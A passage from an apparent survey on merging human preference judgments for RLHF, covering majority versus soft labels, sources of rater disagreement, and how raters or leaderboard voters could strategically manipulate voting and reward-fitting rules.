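Some of this gain probably comes from failed training runs. In the Nigerian Pidgin data, 55% of the posts are negative, and a classifier that always answers "negative" would score about 23.7. The model trained on majority labels scored 23.5. In the Mozambican Portuguese data both scores are 26.5, and in the Kinyarwanda data they are 19.0 and 19.2. These models had apparently learned to give the most common label every time. The clustered methods failed in the same way on other languages, so the averages partly measure how often training failed. Belay and colleagues also scored every method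 against the majority label, so even a real gain would only show that a method predicts that label better, and wouldn't show that it captures minority views better.

Evidence from disputed cases is more favourable to soft labels. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse (2026)* trained the same classifier on majority and soft labels to find arguments that leave a premise unstated. The classifier found 61% of implicit cases, the ones raters disagree about most, with majority labels and 71% with soft labels. Majority voting had turned many of these cases into "no argument" before training. The gain is preliminary, and the experiment did not separate the effect of the labels from that of the training objective used with them. *What Majority Labels Hide* adds that instructions alone may not convey the detail in the labels to a model. Language models did not consistently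 match the raters better when asked to predict a vote count, or to imitate individual raters, than when asked for a single label.

### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies varies only the level of merging. Ali and colleagues changed both the rule and the amount of data. Fang and colleagues kept the data and the model fixed but compared only two kinds of label. Pan and colleagues, in the FGD-Align study, kept the loss fixed in part of their comparison but used language models as the raters. Srewa and colleagues compared several ways of combining scores, all at the process level. Gopinadh and colleagues compared pooled and separate reward models on the same simulated raters but did not train a policy.

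A clean test would need a dataset like MultiPref, in which several identifiable people judge each pair. Researchers would train one starting model on the same judgments in five ways: with majority labels, with weighted soft labels, with individual picks, with separate reward models whose scores are averaged, and as separate policies mixed at the output. They would give each version the same number of training steps and adjust $\beta$ so that every policy moved equally far from the starting model. Otherwise, majority labels could look different only because they produce larger score gaps.

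Raters from the same population who took no part in the training should judge the models by comparing their answers. The researchers would report the average result and the result for the group that each model serves worst. A second round could instead fix the total at 10,000 judgments and test whether a model learns more from five judgments on each of 2,000 pairs than from one on each of 10,000.

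The versions trained on weighted soft labels and on individual picks would serve as a control because their losses are identical. Any difference between them would come from the training process, so a difference between two other versions would count as an effect of the level only if it were clearly larger.

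## Is disagreement between raters error or a difference in values?

The harm from merging judgments before training depends on why raters disagree. A majority label corrects many mistakes when raters share a standard, but it also removes the preferences of raters who want something different from the majority.

The three-to-two split between A and B could come from error or from a difference in values. If one answer is truly better and each rater recognizes it 70% of the time, A has a 70% chance of being the better answer, and the majority of a 101-person panel would almost certainly pick the better one. If 40% of people simply like B more, a panel of 101 would split in about the same proportion, and the majority label would ignore about 40 people instead of two.

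The win share cannot distinguish these cases. A 60% share for A could mean either that everyone picks A six times out of ten or that 60% of people always pick A.

### One hidden truth or many preferences

*Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) contrasts two views of voting. In the statistical view, some options really are better than others, and votes are noisy estimates of which ones are better. In the other view, preferences are personal, and voting is a way to reach a compromise.

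People who take the statistical view start with a noise model, which gives the probability of each vote if a given outcome is correct. They then choose the outcome that makes the recorded votes most probable. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model works this way, estimating one hidden score per answer. This approach is attractive because anyone who dislikes the result can examine the assumption about mistakes and propose a better one.

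In the 18th century, the Marquis de Condorcet assumed that a voter orders any two candidates correctly with a fixed probability above one half. Under that assumption, the ranking most likely to be correct is the one that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgments. In the running example, A-B-C contradicts 4 of the 15 judgments, B-A-C contradicts 5 and B-C-A contradicts 6, so A comes first.

Conitzer and Sandholm show that a different noise model leads to the Borda count. Under this model, with three answers, a rater puts the best one first 57% of the time, second 29% and last 14%, a ratio of 4 to 2 to 1. Three of the five raters put A first and two put it last, so if A is best, the rankings have a relative probability of 4³ × 1² = 64. Three put B second and two put it first, so if B is best, the relative probability is 2³ × 4² = 128. B is therefore twice as likely to be the best answer. Even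 people who agree that there is one truth must decide what kind of errors raters make before they can choose between A and B.

If voters err independently and in the same way, no noise model makes the Copeland ranking the best explanation of the votes in every case. When one ranking best explains two separate batches of votes, it must also best explain the combined batches, because the probabilities multiply. Conitzer and Sandholm construct two batches for which the Copeland rule gives the same ranking, but combining them produces a different winner. This can happen only if some majorities tie or form a cycle, because otherwise the Copeland order is also the most probable one under Condorcet's assumption.

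Supporters of the axiomatic view judge a rule by its properties. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) treats each rater as a voter and each answer as a candidate, and takes it as obvious that the final ranking should agree with unanimous and majority preferences. Collecting more data doesn't fix a rule that breaks such a requirement. Supporters of this view don't need to know whether raters are mistaken, which is a strength when nobody can say what the right answer is. But they have to choose the requirements, and agreement with majorities favours A while Maskin's conditions favour B.

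For a single pair of answers, the axiomatic and statistical views both support choosing the one most raters prefer. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) gives both justifications. Majority rule is the only rule for two options that has a certain set of desirable properties, and it picks the option more likely to be correct if all voters are equally reliable and right more than half the time. The views differ on the losing votes, which are probably mistakes under the statistical view but legitimate, overridden preferences under the axiomatic view.

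### Three roles for a rater

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that how to treat disagreement depends on what raters are there to do. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They can provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they can have authority, meaning that their judgments count because of whom the raters represent, not because the judgments are correct.

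Coyne uses these roles to decide whether developers should reduce several judgments to a single yes or no, or keep the share of raters on each side. The table extends this to whether developers should merge the judgments before, during or after the model learns.

| Role | Coyne's example | What a three-to-two split means | Suitable merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Some raters misjudged what the designers want | One label before training, which the designers may overrule |
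| Evidence about a fact | Is a medication dosage correct? | Some raters are wrong | One label before training, with more weight for experts |
| Evidence about a community | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | The community is probably divided | Shares of raters, as soft labels or in a pooled fit |
| Authority | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse? | Representatives disagree | A rule that people can defend as fair, at any level |

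Questions of authority don't always require late merging. Coyne notes that majority rule is the usual way to settle disputes, and that outvoted people have more reason to accept it when they can win on other issues. The two raters who prefer B to A could accept a majority label if they win on other prompts. If they lose on every prompt about religion, their objection is stronger, and there is a case for giving their group more weight.

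The election question also has a correct answer, since someone did win, but that doesn't settle the raters' role. Coyne argues that whether a chatbot should take a stance or refuse is a question of democratic legitimacy.

The way developers recruit raters can undermine the role they want those raters to play. For InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, OpenAI described its aim as aligning the model to its researchers' preferences, and its screening favoured raters who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time. This screening suits raters who serve as an extension of the researchers, but it would defeat the purpose of giving raters authority of their own. High agreement in a panel selected this way is also poor evidence that the public agrees.

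Vague instructions can also lead raters to disagree without any of them making a mistake, because they are answering different questions. If developers ask only which response is more helpful and harmless, one rater may apply company policy, another may guess what most people think and a third may follow personal conviction. Coyne suggests that this partly explains low agreement between raters. The argument is conceptual, and Coyne calls for experiments on how much instructions change raters' judgments.

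### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues read pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 on which raters disagreed and sorted the likely causes into ten categories, seven of which are in the table. Disagreement on a pair can have several causes.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
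| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Factual or other errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not raters' mistakes. Their evidence is indirect, because they inferred the causes from the answers without asking the raters. For example, a rater may have chosen a shorter answer because the longer one contained an error. When three of the researchers labelled the same pairs, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.59 on one dataset and 0.58 on the other).

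Raters can disagree because the task is unclear, not because one made a mistake or their values differ. One prompt, for example, asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server's qualities, and the other displayed a command prompt. Raters who read the request differently can both be right. Taking a vote would only be a guess at which reading the user intended, whereas asking the user would settle it.

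Safety judgments often involve trade-offs between principles. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, describe a user who reports tiredness and trouble concentrating. A rater who puts accuracy first, one who wants to send people to experts and one who wants to reduce anxiety may each choose a different reply. But in two safety datasets, Buyl and colleagues found that raters often used their discretion arbitrarily, so a rater who goes against one principle isn't always following another.

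Even when raters disagree because some have made clear mistakes, the majority label is not always right. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examines 91 conversations on which a majority of human raters and a majority of language models disagreed about the user's intent, although both applied the same written definitions of harm. Raters often put a conversation in a neighbouring category. They also flagged death threats with no identifiable target, and political criticism of public figures, without working through the definition. If most raters misread a definition in the same way, adding raters only makes the wrong label look more certain.

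### When several answers are acceptable

Raters who choose between two answers may find both acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, let 20 people in Malaysia accept or reject each of three answers to a prompt, so they could accept all or none. Three people judged each of the 107 prompts, most of which were about questions where cultural, religious or regional background might matter. *Hidden Consensus* gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which can be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

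On 85 prompts (79%), two or more answers each had the support of at least two of the three raters. Keeping only the most accepted answer would discard the other answers that a majority supported. The answer in one of the three positions was the most accepted on only 14 prompts but had majority support on 73.

The 79% is weaker evidence of shared but differing values than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had done so at random, at least two answers would have won majority support on about 80% of prompts. The figure therefore mostly reflects how lenient the participants were. Their written reasons for each judgment are more informative. Chua and colleagues found that participants often gave coherent local, practical or cultural reasons for accepting answers that a single-winner rule would drop.

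Accept-or-reject judgments still record whether a rater finds an answer acceptable, which comparisons don't. In the running example, the two raters who put A last might find it perfectly acceptable or offensive, and always answering A would be much harder to defend if they found it offensive.

### Raters who contradict themselves

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a position paper by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), questions whether a judgment always expresses a preference. It uses PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, to compare scores that the same rater gave to identical or nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of 683 such pairs (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. A check in the appendix on a much larger set of pairs found a rate of 55%, so the true rate is uncertain.

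They then examined 44 cases in which the same rater gave identical exchanges very different scores. They attributed 57% to the rater having no real opinion. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They put another 32% down to opinions formed on the spot, depending on which consideration came to mind. These percentages describe only cases chosen for their inconsistency, and the researchers inferred the causes without interviewing anyone.

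Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts in a different dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). In that dataset, 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. The raters never saw the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by comparing how much a person's ratings varied across prompts on one theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts that the person had rated.

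They simulated panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with using all the raters, using only the more consistent half changed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Only the two counts together, 28 prompts, come close to 18.6%. Filtering out the inconsistent raters therefore seems to flip about 11% of the labels.

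The measure may also penalize careful judgment. Li and colleagues designed the dataset to range from harmless to clearly harmful prompts. A rater who distinguishes a research question about self-harm from a request for instructions gives varied scores within that theme, while someone who rates everything about self-harm at 90 looks consistent. The steadier half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign that unstable judgments tend to be permissive, but a filter that removes permissive raters could also remove people with different values.

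They tested the effect of wording more directly, with three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater scored a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. With only three pairs, this rate is weak evidence about prompts in general.

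### How to tell error from values

Repeating questions can provide the information that a single win share lacks. If 60% of all picks favour A because everyone wavers in the same way, a person's two picks match 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If everyone has a fixed preference, they match every time. For a matching rate $m$, the share of the variation in picks that comes from lasting differences between people is

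$$\frac{m - 0.52}{1 - 0.52}$$

A matching rate of 80% gives 58%, and the rest is wavering. The calculation assumes that people don't remember their earlier pick. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between and preferably in another session. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 judgments at $0.50 each costs $250. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per person, which identifies only very erratic raters, because even with 20 repeats a rater whose true matching rate is 80% will often show a rate anywhere from 70% to 90%.

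A rater's consistency doesn't prove that a judgment is right or that it expresses a value. A rater can repeat the same factual error, or consistently take "helpful" to mean informative while others take it to mean comforting.

If raters fall into stable groups, that is further evidence that their differences are lasting. Developers can sort raters into groups using half of the prompts, then check whether the groups still predict choices on the other half better than a pooled model does. Groups that arose from chance mistakes should lose their advantage on the second half. Sorting by demographics is a weaker test. In PluriHarms, personal characteristics explained about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, or 7% with combinations of characteristics, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Li and colleagues found that fitting models to individual raters improved predictions. Part of that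 gain could come from some raters simply giving higher or lower scores than others, so a test on comparisons would be more convincing.

Asking raters for their reasons can distinguish cases that the other tests cannot. Suppose the two raters who prefer B to A still prefer it a week later. If they say A gives a wrong date, the developers should check the date, because the two may be right and the other three wrong. If they say A is too long, the disagreement is about taste, and a soft label or a choice between models can preserve it. If they understood the prompt differently, the developers should clarify it and ask everyone again. Raters also need an "unsure" option, since a forced choice can make someone with no opinion appear to have a preference. People may invent reasons after choosing, so a stated reason is more credible when it also predicts their choices on other prompts.

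## Can raters manipulate the result? Borda count and the alternatives

The tests for telling error from values assume that raters report what they think. But a rater who knows how developers merge the picks might choose an answer they like less to push the finished model towards their favourite. A merging rule is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by misreporting in this way, whatever the other raters report.

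A majority vote between two answers is strategyproof, because a rater who prefers A and votes for B can only help B. With a third answer, a rater's choice between B and C can decide whether A comes first.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that ordinary voting rules cannot avoid this problem. Their theorem covers rules that accept any combination of rankings and pick one winner without using chance, where at least three answers can win. If such a rule is strategyproof, it is a dictatorship, meaning that the same person's favourite always wins.

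Under any other rule, some combination of rankings gives a rater a reason to misreport their own, though the theorem doesn't establish how often this happens. Developers who want a strategyproof rule have to drop one of the theorem's assumptions. They can limit the choice to two answers, assume that raters' preferences have a particular form, or use a rule that involves chance.

### Who would misreport, and what they must know

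Raters who never use the finished model have little reason to manipulate it. But according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, labelers may be ideologically motivated, and the contracting process affects who the labelers are. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of raters who systematically misreport to reinforce narratives they favour. The risk is probably greater when a company learns from the public, since anyone with a stake can take part. Someone with several accounts can also vote several times. Conitzer and colleagues mention a separate property, false-name-proofness, for rules under which voting several times never helps.

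A manipulator also needs information. In the running example, the three A-raters must know that B is A's main rival and that C is too weak to win. Raters who see only two answers at a time and none of the other raters' picks have to guess. Conitzer and colleagues note that this ignorance may weaken the incentive to manipulate, but they compare relying on it to relying on obscurity for computer security.

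Language models standing in for raters could receive the missing information directly. In the benchmark *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize* (2026), each simulated voter is given its assigned ranking, everyone else's ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order. One version of the instructions stresses honest voting, while another asks for the ballot that produces the best achievable winner. This set-up is closer to the theorem's worst case than to ordinary annotation, because human raters rarely know this much.

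### Burying a rival under the Borda count

The pooled fit ranks answers by their Borda totals, and Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out that this can give raters a reason to misreport. The usual method is burying, which means ranking a strong rival lower than they actually judge it to be. In the running example, B wins with a total of 1.4 against 1.2 for A. The A-raters already rank A first, so they can't raise it, but they can lower B by reporting A, C, B instead of A, B, C. The table shows the sums of win shares for different numbers of false reports.

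| Reports | A | B | C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone honest | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | B |
| One A-rater buries B | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | A and B tie |
| Two A-raters bury B | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | A |
| Three A-raters bury B | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | A |
| Three A-raters bury B, and the other two report C, B, A | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 | C |

Each false report changes only one pick, the choice between B and C, but it can have a large effect on the trained model. If the starting model gives the three answers equally often and $\beta = 5$, the trained model gives A 18% of the time when everyone is honest, 50% when one A-rater falsely ranks B below C, and 76% when two do.

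The last row shows the danger of burying. The two B-raters can respond by ranking C first, since they prefer C to A. C then wins, although all five raters prefer B to C.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes a measure of such incentives used in auction research. A participant's regret is the most they could gain by misreporting while everyone else's reports stay fixed. Suppose an A-rater values A at 1, B at 0.1 and C at 0. If this rater alone buries B, their expected value at $\beta = 5$ rises from 0.26 to 0.55. If they value B at 0.9 instead, it rises only from 0.92 to 0.94. Developers could estimate regret by changing one rater's picks and retraining, but An and Du warn that a weak search for the best lie makes a rule look safer than it is.

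### Majority labels and cycles

Majority labels already put A first in the running example, so the three raters who prefer A have no reason to lie. The other two can't change the result by lying, because they already pick B and C over A, and A still wins both comparisons three to two.

Leaving ties aside, raters can manipulate majority labels only if the majorities form a cycle or a lie can create one. Suppose A is the Condorcet winner and one rater's lie makes B the Condorcet winner instead. The lie must have reversed the majority between A and B, so the rater must have switched from A to B on that pair. The rater therefore preferred A, and the lie led to a result they liked less.

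A lie that creates a cycle can pay. Suppose three raters hold these rankings:

- A, B, C
- C, A, B
- B, A, C

A beats both B and C two to one. If the third rater reports B, C, A, then C beats A, while A still beats B and B still beats C. Each answer now wins one comparison, so all three have the same Copeland score. If a random draw breaks the tie, the third rater has replaced a certain win for A with an equal chance of each answer winning. The rater gains from this if they value A at less than the average of their values for B and C.

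In training, the tie gives all three answers the same reward, so the policy keeps the starting model's probabilities. If the starting model gives B 60% of the time and the other two 20% each, lying benefits a rater whose value for A is less than three quarters of the way from their value for C to their value for B.

The same lie works against a maximal lottery, which always picks A when the reports are honest but picks each answer a third of the time when one is false. Nash learning is designed to learn this lottery, so it has the same weakness.

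### When burying doesn't pay

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that the pooled fit is strategyproof under idealized conditions. The proof assumes that raters value an answer by a weighted sum of its features and always pick the answer they value more. It also assumes that the finished model faces the same pairs of answers as the raters did, equally often, and chooses between them with the probabilities that the fit predicts.

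Like the Borda result, the proof relies on each answer's predicted wins matching its actual wins. In the running example, the model would choose A in 40% of cases (1.2 out of 3), B in 47% and C in 13%. If two A-raters bury B, A's share stays at 40% because no pick involving A has changed, while B falls to 33% and C rises to 27%. The A-raters have only replaced some B answers with C, which they like less.

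A chatbot can give any of the three answers to the same prompt, so probability that B loses can go to A. Strong optimization increases the incentive to bury B, because most of the probability goes to the answer with the highest score. Limiting optimization therefore also gives raters less reason to lie. For example, if two A-raters who value B at 0.9 buried it at $\beta = 1$, their expected value would fall from 0.84 to 0.72. At $\beta = 5$, they would gain slightly.

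### The median and the average

Raters can also manipulate the result on a rating scale by exaggerating. Conitzer and colleagues describe an evaluator who thinks a response deserves a 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it a 6. If the evaluator reports 3, the average is 5. If the evaluator reports 0, the average falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 they think it deserves.

The median is 6 in both cases. An evaluator below the median can't pull it down by going lower, and reporting above 6 can only push it up. The median is therefore strategyproof if each evaluator only wants the merged rating to be as close as possible to their own. The economist Hervé Moulin studied this kind of preference in 1980. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply here because such preferences exclude many rankings. For example, someone whose ideal rating is 3 can't prefer 8 to 5.

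The protection disappears when raters care about which of several answers wins. Suppose three raters score two answers, X and Y, and the answer with the higher median wins.

| Rater | X | Y, honest | Y, if the first rater lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Second | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Third | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Median | 6 | 7 | 4 |

With honest scores, Y wins with a median of 7 to X's 6, and two of the three raters prefer it. The first rater prefers X and can make it win by giving Y a 0. This moves Y's median away from the first rater's honest score of 7, but this rater only cares that X wins. A chatbot's reward model always compares answers, so taking the median rating of each answer does not make training strategyproof.

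### One dishonest rater among many

Kleine Buening and colleagues study methods that fit a separate reward model to each rater. In their model, each rater values answers by a weighted sum of known features, and a dishonest rater always picks answers as if they had different weights. They prove that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor a method by Zhong and colleagues that adds up the raters' rewards is strategyproof.

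Their example of manipulating the sum has two raters, two features and two answers. The first answer has half a unit of each feature, and the second has three quarters of a unit of one feature and none of the other. Each rater cares about only one feature, and not the same one. If both raters pick honestly, the first answer wins with a total of 1 against 0.75. But the rater who cares about the second answer's feature can claim to dislike the other feature just as strongly. The first answer then appears to be worth 0 to this rater, so its total falls to 0.5 and the second answer wins. The rater's true benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

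In the worst case, a single dishonest rater can destroy nearly all the benefit. Suppose everyone except one rater mildly prefers answer $a$. Answer $b$ has a lot of some feature that nobody cares about and is worth almost nothing to anyone, though the remaining rater likes it very slightly. If that rater pretends to care about the feature as much as the method allows, this false preference outweighs all the others combined.

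This can happen only if the other raters' preferences are so weak that together they just match the strongest preference one person can report. Scaling every rater's weights to the same length would limit the damage, but it would also treat everyone's stakes as equal. The pooled fit limits the damage too, because each rater gets at most one vote per comparison.

#### The price of strategyproofness

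Strategyproof methods can also fall well short of the best possible total benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any such method with $k$ raters achieves at most $1/k$ of that benefit in the worst case. They treat answers as candidates, so that a strategyproof training method becomes a strategyproof voting rule, and then apply the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem.

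Suppose each of five raters has a different favourite worth 1 to them, all five share a second choice worth 0.99 to each, and everything else is worth nothing. The shared second choice is worth 4.95 in total, while a dictator's favourite, or one of the five favourites drawn by lot, is worth 1. Gibbard's work on rules that use chance shows that the only other strategyproof rules choose between two fixed answers, and these do no better when there are many answers.

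#### Taking the median of raters' weights

To avoid this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that a policy can set each feature independently, so that it could make answers longer without making them more formal. Their algorithm fits a reward model to each rater and takes the median of the raters' weights for each feature. To allow for estimation error, it scores each policy using the least favourable medians that are plausible given the data.

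If each rater's reported weights could be estimated exactly, the algorithm would be strategyproof. The best policy would then raise every feature with a positive median weight as far as possible and lower every feature with a negative one. A rater who likes long answers couldn't turn a negative median weight on length positive by exaggerating, because their own weight is already positive. Errors in estimating the weights leave a small incentive to lie. The upper limit on the gain from lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per rater, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The limit also depends on how well each rater's comparisons cover every policy that a lie could bring about, while ordinary guarantees require good coverage of only the best policy.

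Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the algorithm approaches the best average result as the number of raters and comparisons grows. The proof treats the median and the average of a large group as nearly equal, which is wrong when preferences are lopsided. In the Pell Grant example, the median student loses one unit from seeing the information, while students gain 3.2 on average, so the algorithm would hide the information no matter how many raters there were. The assumption that features are independent is also doubtful for language, because more detailed answers are usually longer. The results are theoretical, and nobody has shown how the algorithm performs with a large language model.

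### Paying for honest reports

Park and colleagues show that raters can also gain by lying when their percentages are pooled by taking the lowest figure for each answer and rescaling. If all raters but one give the first of two answers 20%, and the last rater gives it 60%, its pooled figure is a third. If the last rater instead reports about 87%, the pooled figure rises to 60%, which is what this rater wanted. This works however many other raters there are.

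Other pooling rules are harder to manipulate. With five raters, the geometric mean gives the first answer 26% if everyone is honest, and the dissenting rater would have to claim 99.95% to raise it to 60%. An ordinary average gives it 28%, and the dissenting rater could not raise that above 36% with any claim.

Park and colleagues remove the incentive by charging raters for the effect of their reports on others. They measure how far the pooled result is from each person's opinion and choose the result with the smallest total distance. Rater $i$ then pays

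$$c_i = \sum_{j \neq i} d(P_j, p) - \min_{q} \sum_{j \neq i} d(P_j, q)$$

where $P_j$ is what rater $j$ reports, $p$ is the pooled result and $d$ is the distance. The last term is the smallest total distance that the others could have had without rater $i$, who can't affect it. What rater $i$ wants to minimize is therefore their own distance from the result plus everyone else's. The pooling rule already minimizes this total if rater $i$ reports honestly, so lying can't help. Park and colleagues prove that their whole family of pooling rules can work this way, each with its own distance.

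The scheme assumes that raters' dissatisfaction with the result can be measured in the same units as the charge. A wealthy campaigner might gladly pay the charge. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose it as a tax, or that a company could adjust what it pays raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

The economics survey mentions older peer-prediction schemes, which pay people based on how their reports relate to those of others when nobody can check the truth. The simplest version pays two raters when they agree. Someone who knows that 60% of people prefer A then earns more by picking A, even if they prefer B. A badly designed payment can therefore remove honest disagreement from the data.

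### Suspicious experts in the analytic hierarchy process

Decision analysts face the same problem with small panels. Kułakowski and colleagues describe six experts who compare four options. Their merged weights are 0.37 for the first option and 0.31 for the second. The organizer wants the second option to win and adds two experts who give it more than 40% of the total weight and the first only about a tenth. The merged weights become 0.27 and 0.33, so the second option wins. Taking the median weight of each option instead would have kept the first ahead, at 0.36 to 0.31.

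Merging at a different stage would not have helped, since the row geometric mean, which they use here, gives the same ranking either way.

Kułakowski and colleagues propose two ways to reduce the influence of suspicious experts. One gives less weight to experts whose priorities are far from the group's. The other gives less weight to experts who contradict themselves, for example by calling X twice as good as Y, Y three times as good as Z, and X only as good as Z. The researchers reason that someone hurriedly inventing answers to questions in random order will probably be less consistent.

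The outlier test can treat a sincere minority as dishonest, as the Dawid-Skene method does, and the consistency test can penalize honest people who are careless. A well-prepared manipulator could pass the consistency test, and a large enough group of manipulators would shift the average that defines an outlier. Kułakowski and colleagues also cite a game-theoretic analysis by Sasaki, who found that honest pairwise judgments are the best strategy only in very few situations.

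### Leaderboards that use the same formula

Public leaderboards rank language models by asking users which of two anonymous models gave the better reply, then fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these rankings share the weaknesses of the Borda count. It uses over 100,000 votes on 55 models and simulates three kinds of manipulation: false votes, extra entries that hurt a rival, and questions chosen to suit one model.

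Each kind of manipulation raised some models by 15 to 20 places, and combining extra entries with chosen questions raised one by 45. These were the largest gains. Extra entries typically moved a model by only one to seven places. False votes could raise many models by two or three places even when they made up less than 2% of the total. Fleisig and colleagues worked with stored data rather than a live ranking. They estimate that the number of false votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the leaderboard's size.

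One defence they tested borrows from the harmonic Borda count, which gives a voter's first choice one point, the second a half and the third a third. Ranking a rival dishonestly low therefore takes fewer points from it. With this defence, the largest gain from extra entries fell from 15 places to 8, though the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. Nauru uses the harmonic count in elections, and Kiribati has used the ordinary one. Fleisig and colleagues cite studies that found strategic voting in both countries, but with much less effect in Nauru. In the running example, A wins under the harmonic count even when raters report honestly, by 3.67 points to 3.5.

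These results apply only partly to training. The formula is the same, so false picks can shift a reward model too. But developers usually choose the prompts and answers, and a hired rater can't add entries or decide what to judge. Training also involves far more answers than a leaderboard has models, so a rater can't push down one particular answer across thousands of comparisons. They can still push down a style, for example by picking against detailed answers on every prompt, and the reward model will generalize from those picks.

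People who prepare the answers have more power than any one rater, because adding near-duplicates of an answer can change which answer the pooled fit ranks first. Companies that train on public votes are closest to the leaderboard case, because users choose the prompts as well as the winners.

### Leaving the choice to chance

A mixture that gives each rater a fixed share of the replies is a random dictatorship. In the running example, each rater controls 20% of the replies, so the system answers A 60% of the time and B 40%. A rater who names a false favourite only replaces their own choice with one they like less, so the rule is strategyproof. Gibbard showed in 1977 that when there are three or more answers and raters may hold any preferences, random dictatorships are the only strategyproof rules that always choose an answer every rater ranks first.

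According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, a rule is strategyproof exactly when each person in effect gets their favourite item from a menu that depends only on other people's reports. In a random dictatorship, each rater can choose any answer for their own share. Matching each user to a model of their own preferences works similarly, as long as the user's report affects nobody else's replies.

The guarantee against manipulation holds only if the shares in the mixture don't depend on the raters' reports. Kim and colleagues' proportional method loses it by calculating the mixture from win shares. If one rater ranks the answers A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, the method gives each answer a third of the time. If the second rater instead reports C, A, B, it gives A and C half the time each and never gives B. The second rater benefits from this false report if they value B below the midpoint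 of their values for A and C.

Under a random dictatorship, raters lose the benefit of compromises. If the A-raters value B at 0.9, always answering B gives an average value of 0.94, while the mixture gives 0.74. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this loss can be arbitrarily large when a few people care strongly and most people weakly want the opposite. In the Pell Grant example, the system would show the information in only 20% of replies.

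They also fitted preference models to people's real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot replies and trolley problems. The random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best possible average value, because these data contained no extreme conflicts of this kind. In the chatbot data, the random dictatorship, the pooled fit and the policy with the highest average value each still left some of the 2,387 people worse off than a model that chose at random would have.

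Developers do not need to keep a separate model for each rater. Under the same linear assumptions, Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can, through the randomness of its answers, match or closely approximate the lottery's average effect on each person.

### How the levels compare

Merging judgments early doesn't by itself prevent manipulation. A rule that keeps only unanimous pairs lets any rater remove a pair by disagreeing, and HelpSteer3's filter lets any rater remove one by rejecting both answers. In the running example, one A-rater could remove the only unanimous label by picking C over B. Weighting raters by reliability can also be exploited, since a rater can earn a high weight by judging honestly where they have no stake and then lie where they do.

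Process-level methods differ in how far one person can push the result. The pooled fit limits each rater to one vote per comparison, while methods that average separate scores also let raters gain influence by exaggerating their preferences. Under the worst-off rule, a group gains by appearing worse off than it is. However, keeping separate models preserves a record of who made each pick, which developers need to detect suspicious patterns or take medians.

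Only some output-level methods are safer. Random dictatorship is strategyproof because each rater's share is fixed in advance, but a maximal lottery, which also mixes answers, can be manipulated.

| Rule | Level | What it resists | Where it fails, or what it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels (Copeland) | Input | Exaggeration, and burying when no lie can create a cycle | Lies that create or exploit a cycle |
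| Median rating of each answer | Input | Exaggeration by raters who only want the rating near their own | Raters who care which answer wins |
| Pooled opinions with charges | Input | All misreporting, if raters weigh the charge as assumed | Raters must accept the charges |
| Pooled fit (Borda) | Process | Exaggeration beyond one vote per comparison | Burying |
| Average of separate reward models | Process | Little | Burying and exaggeration |
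| Worst-off rule | Process | Little | Raters who appear worse off than they are |
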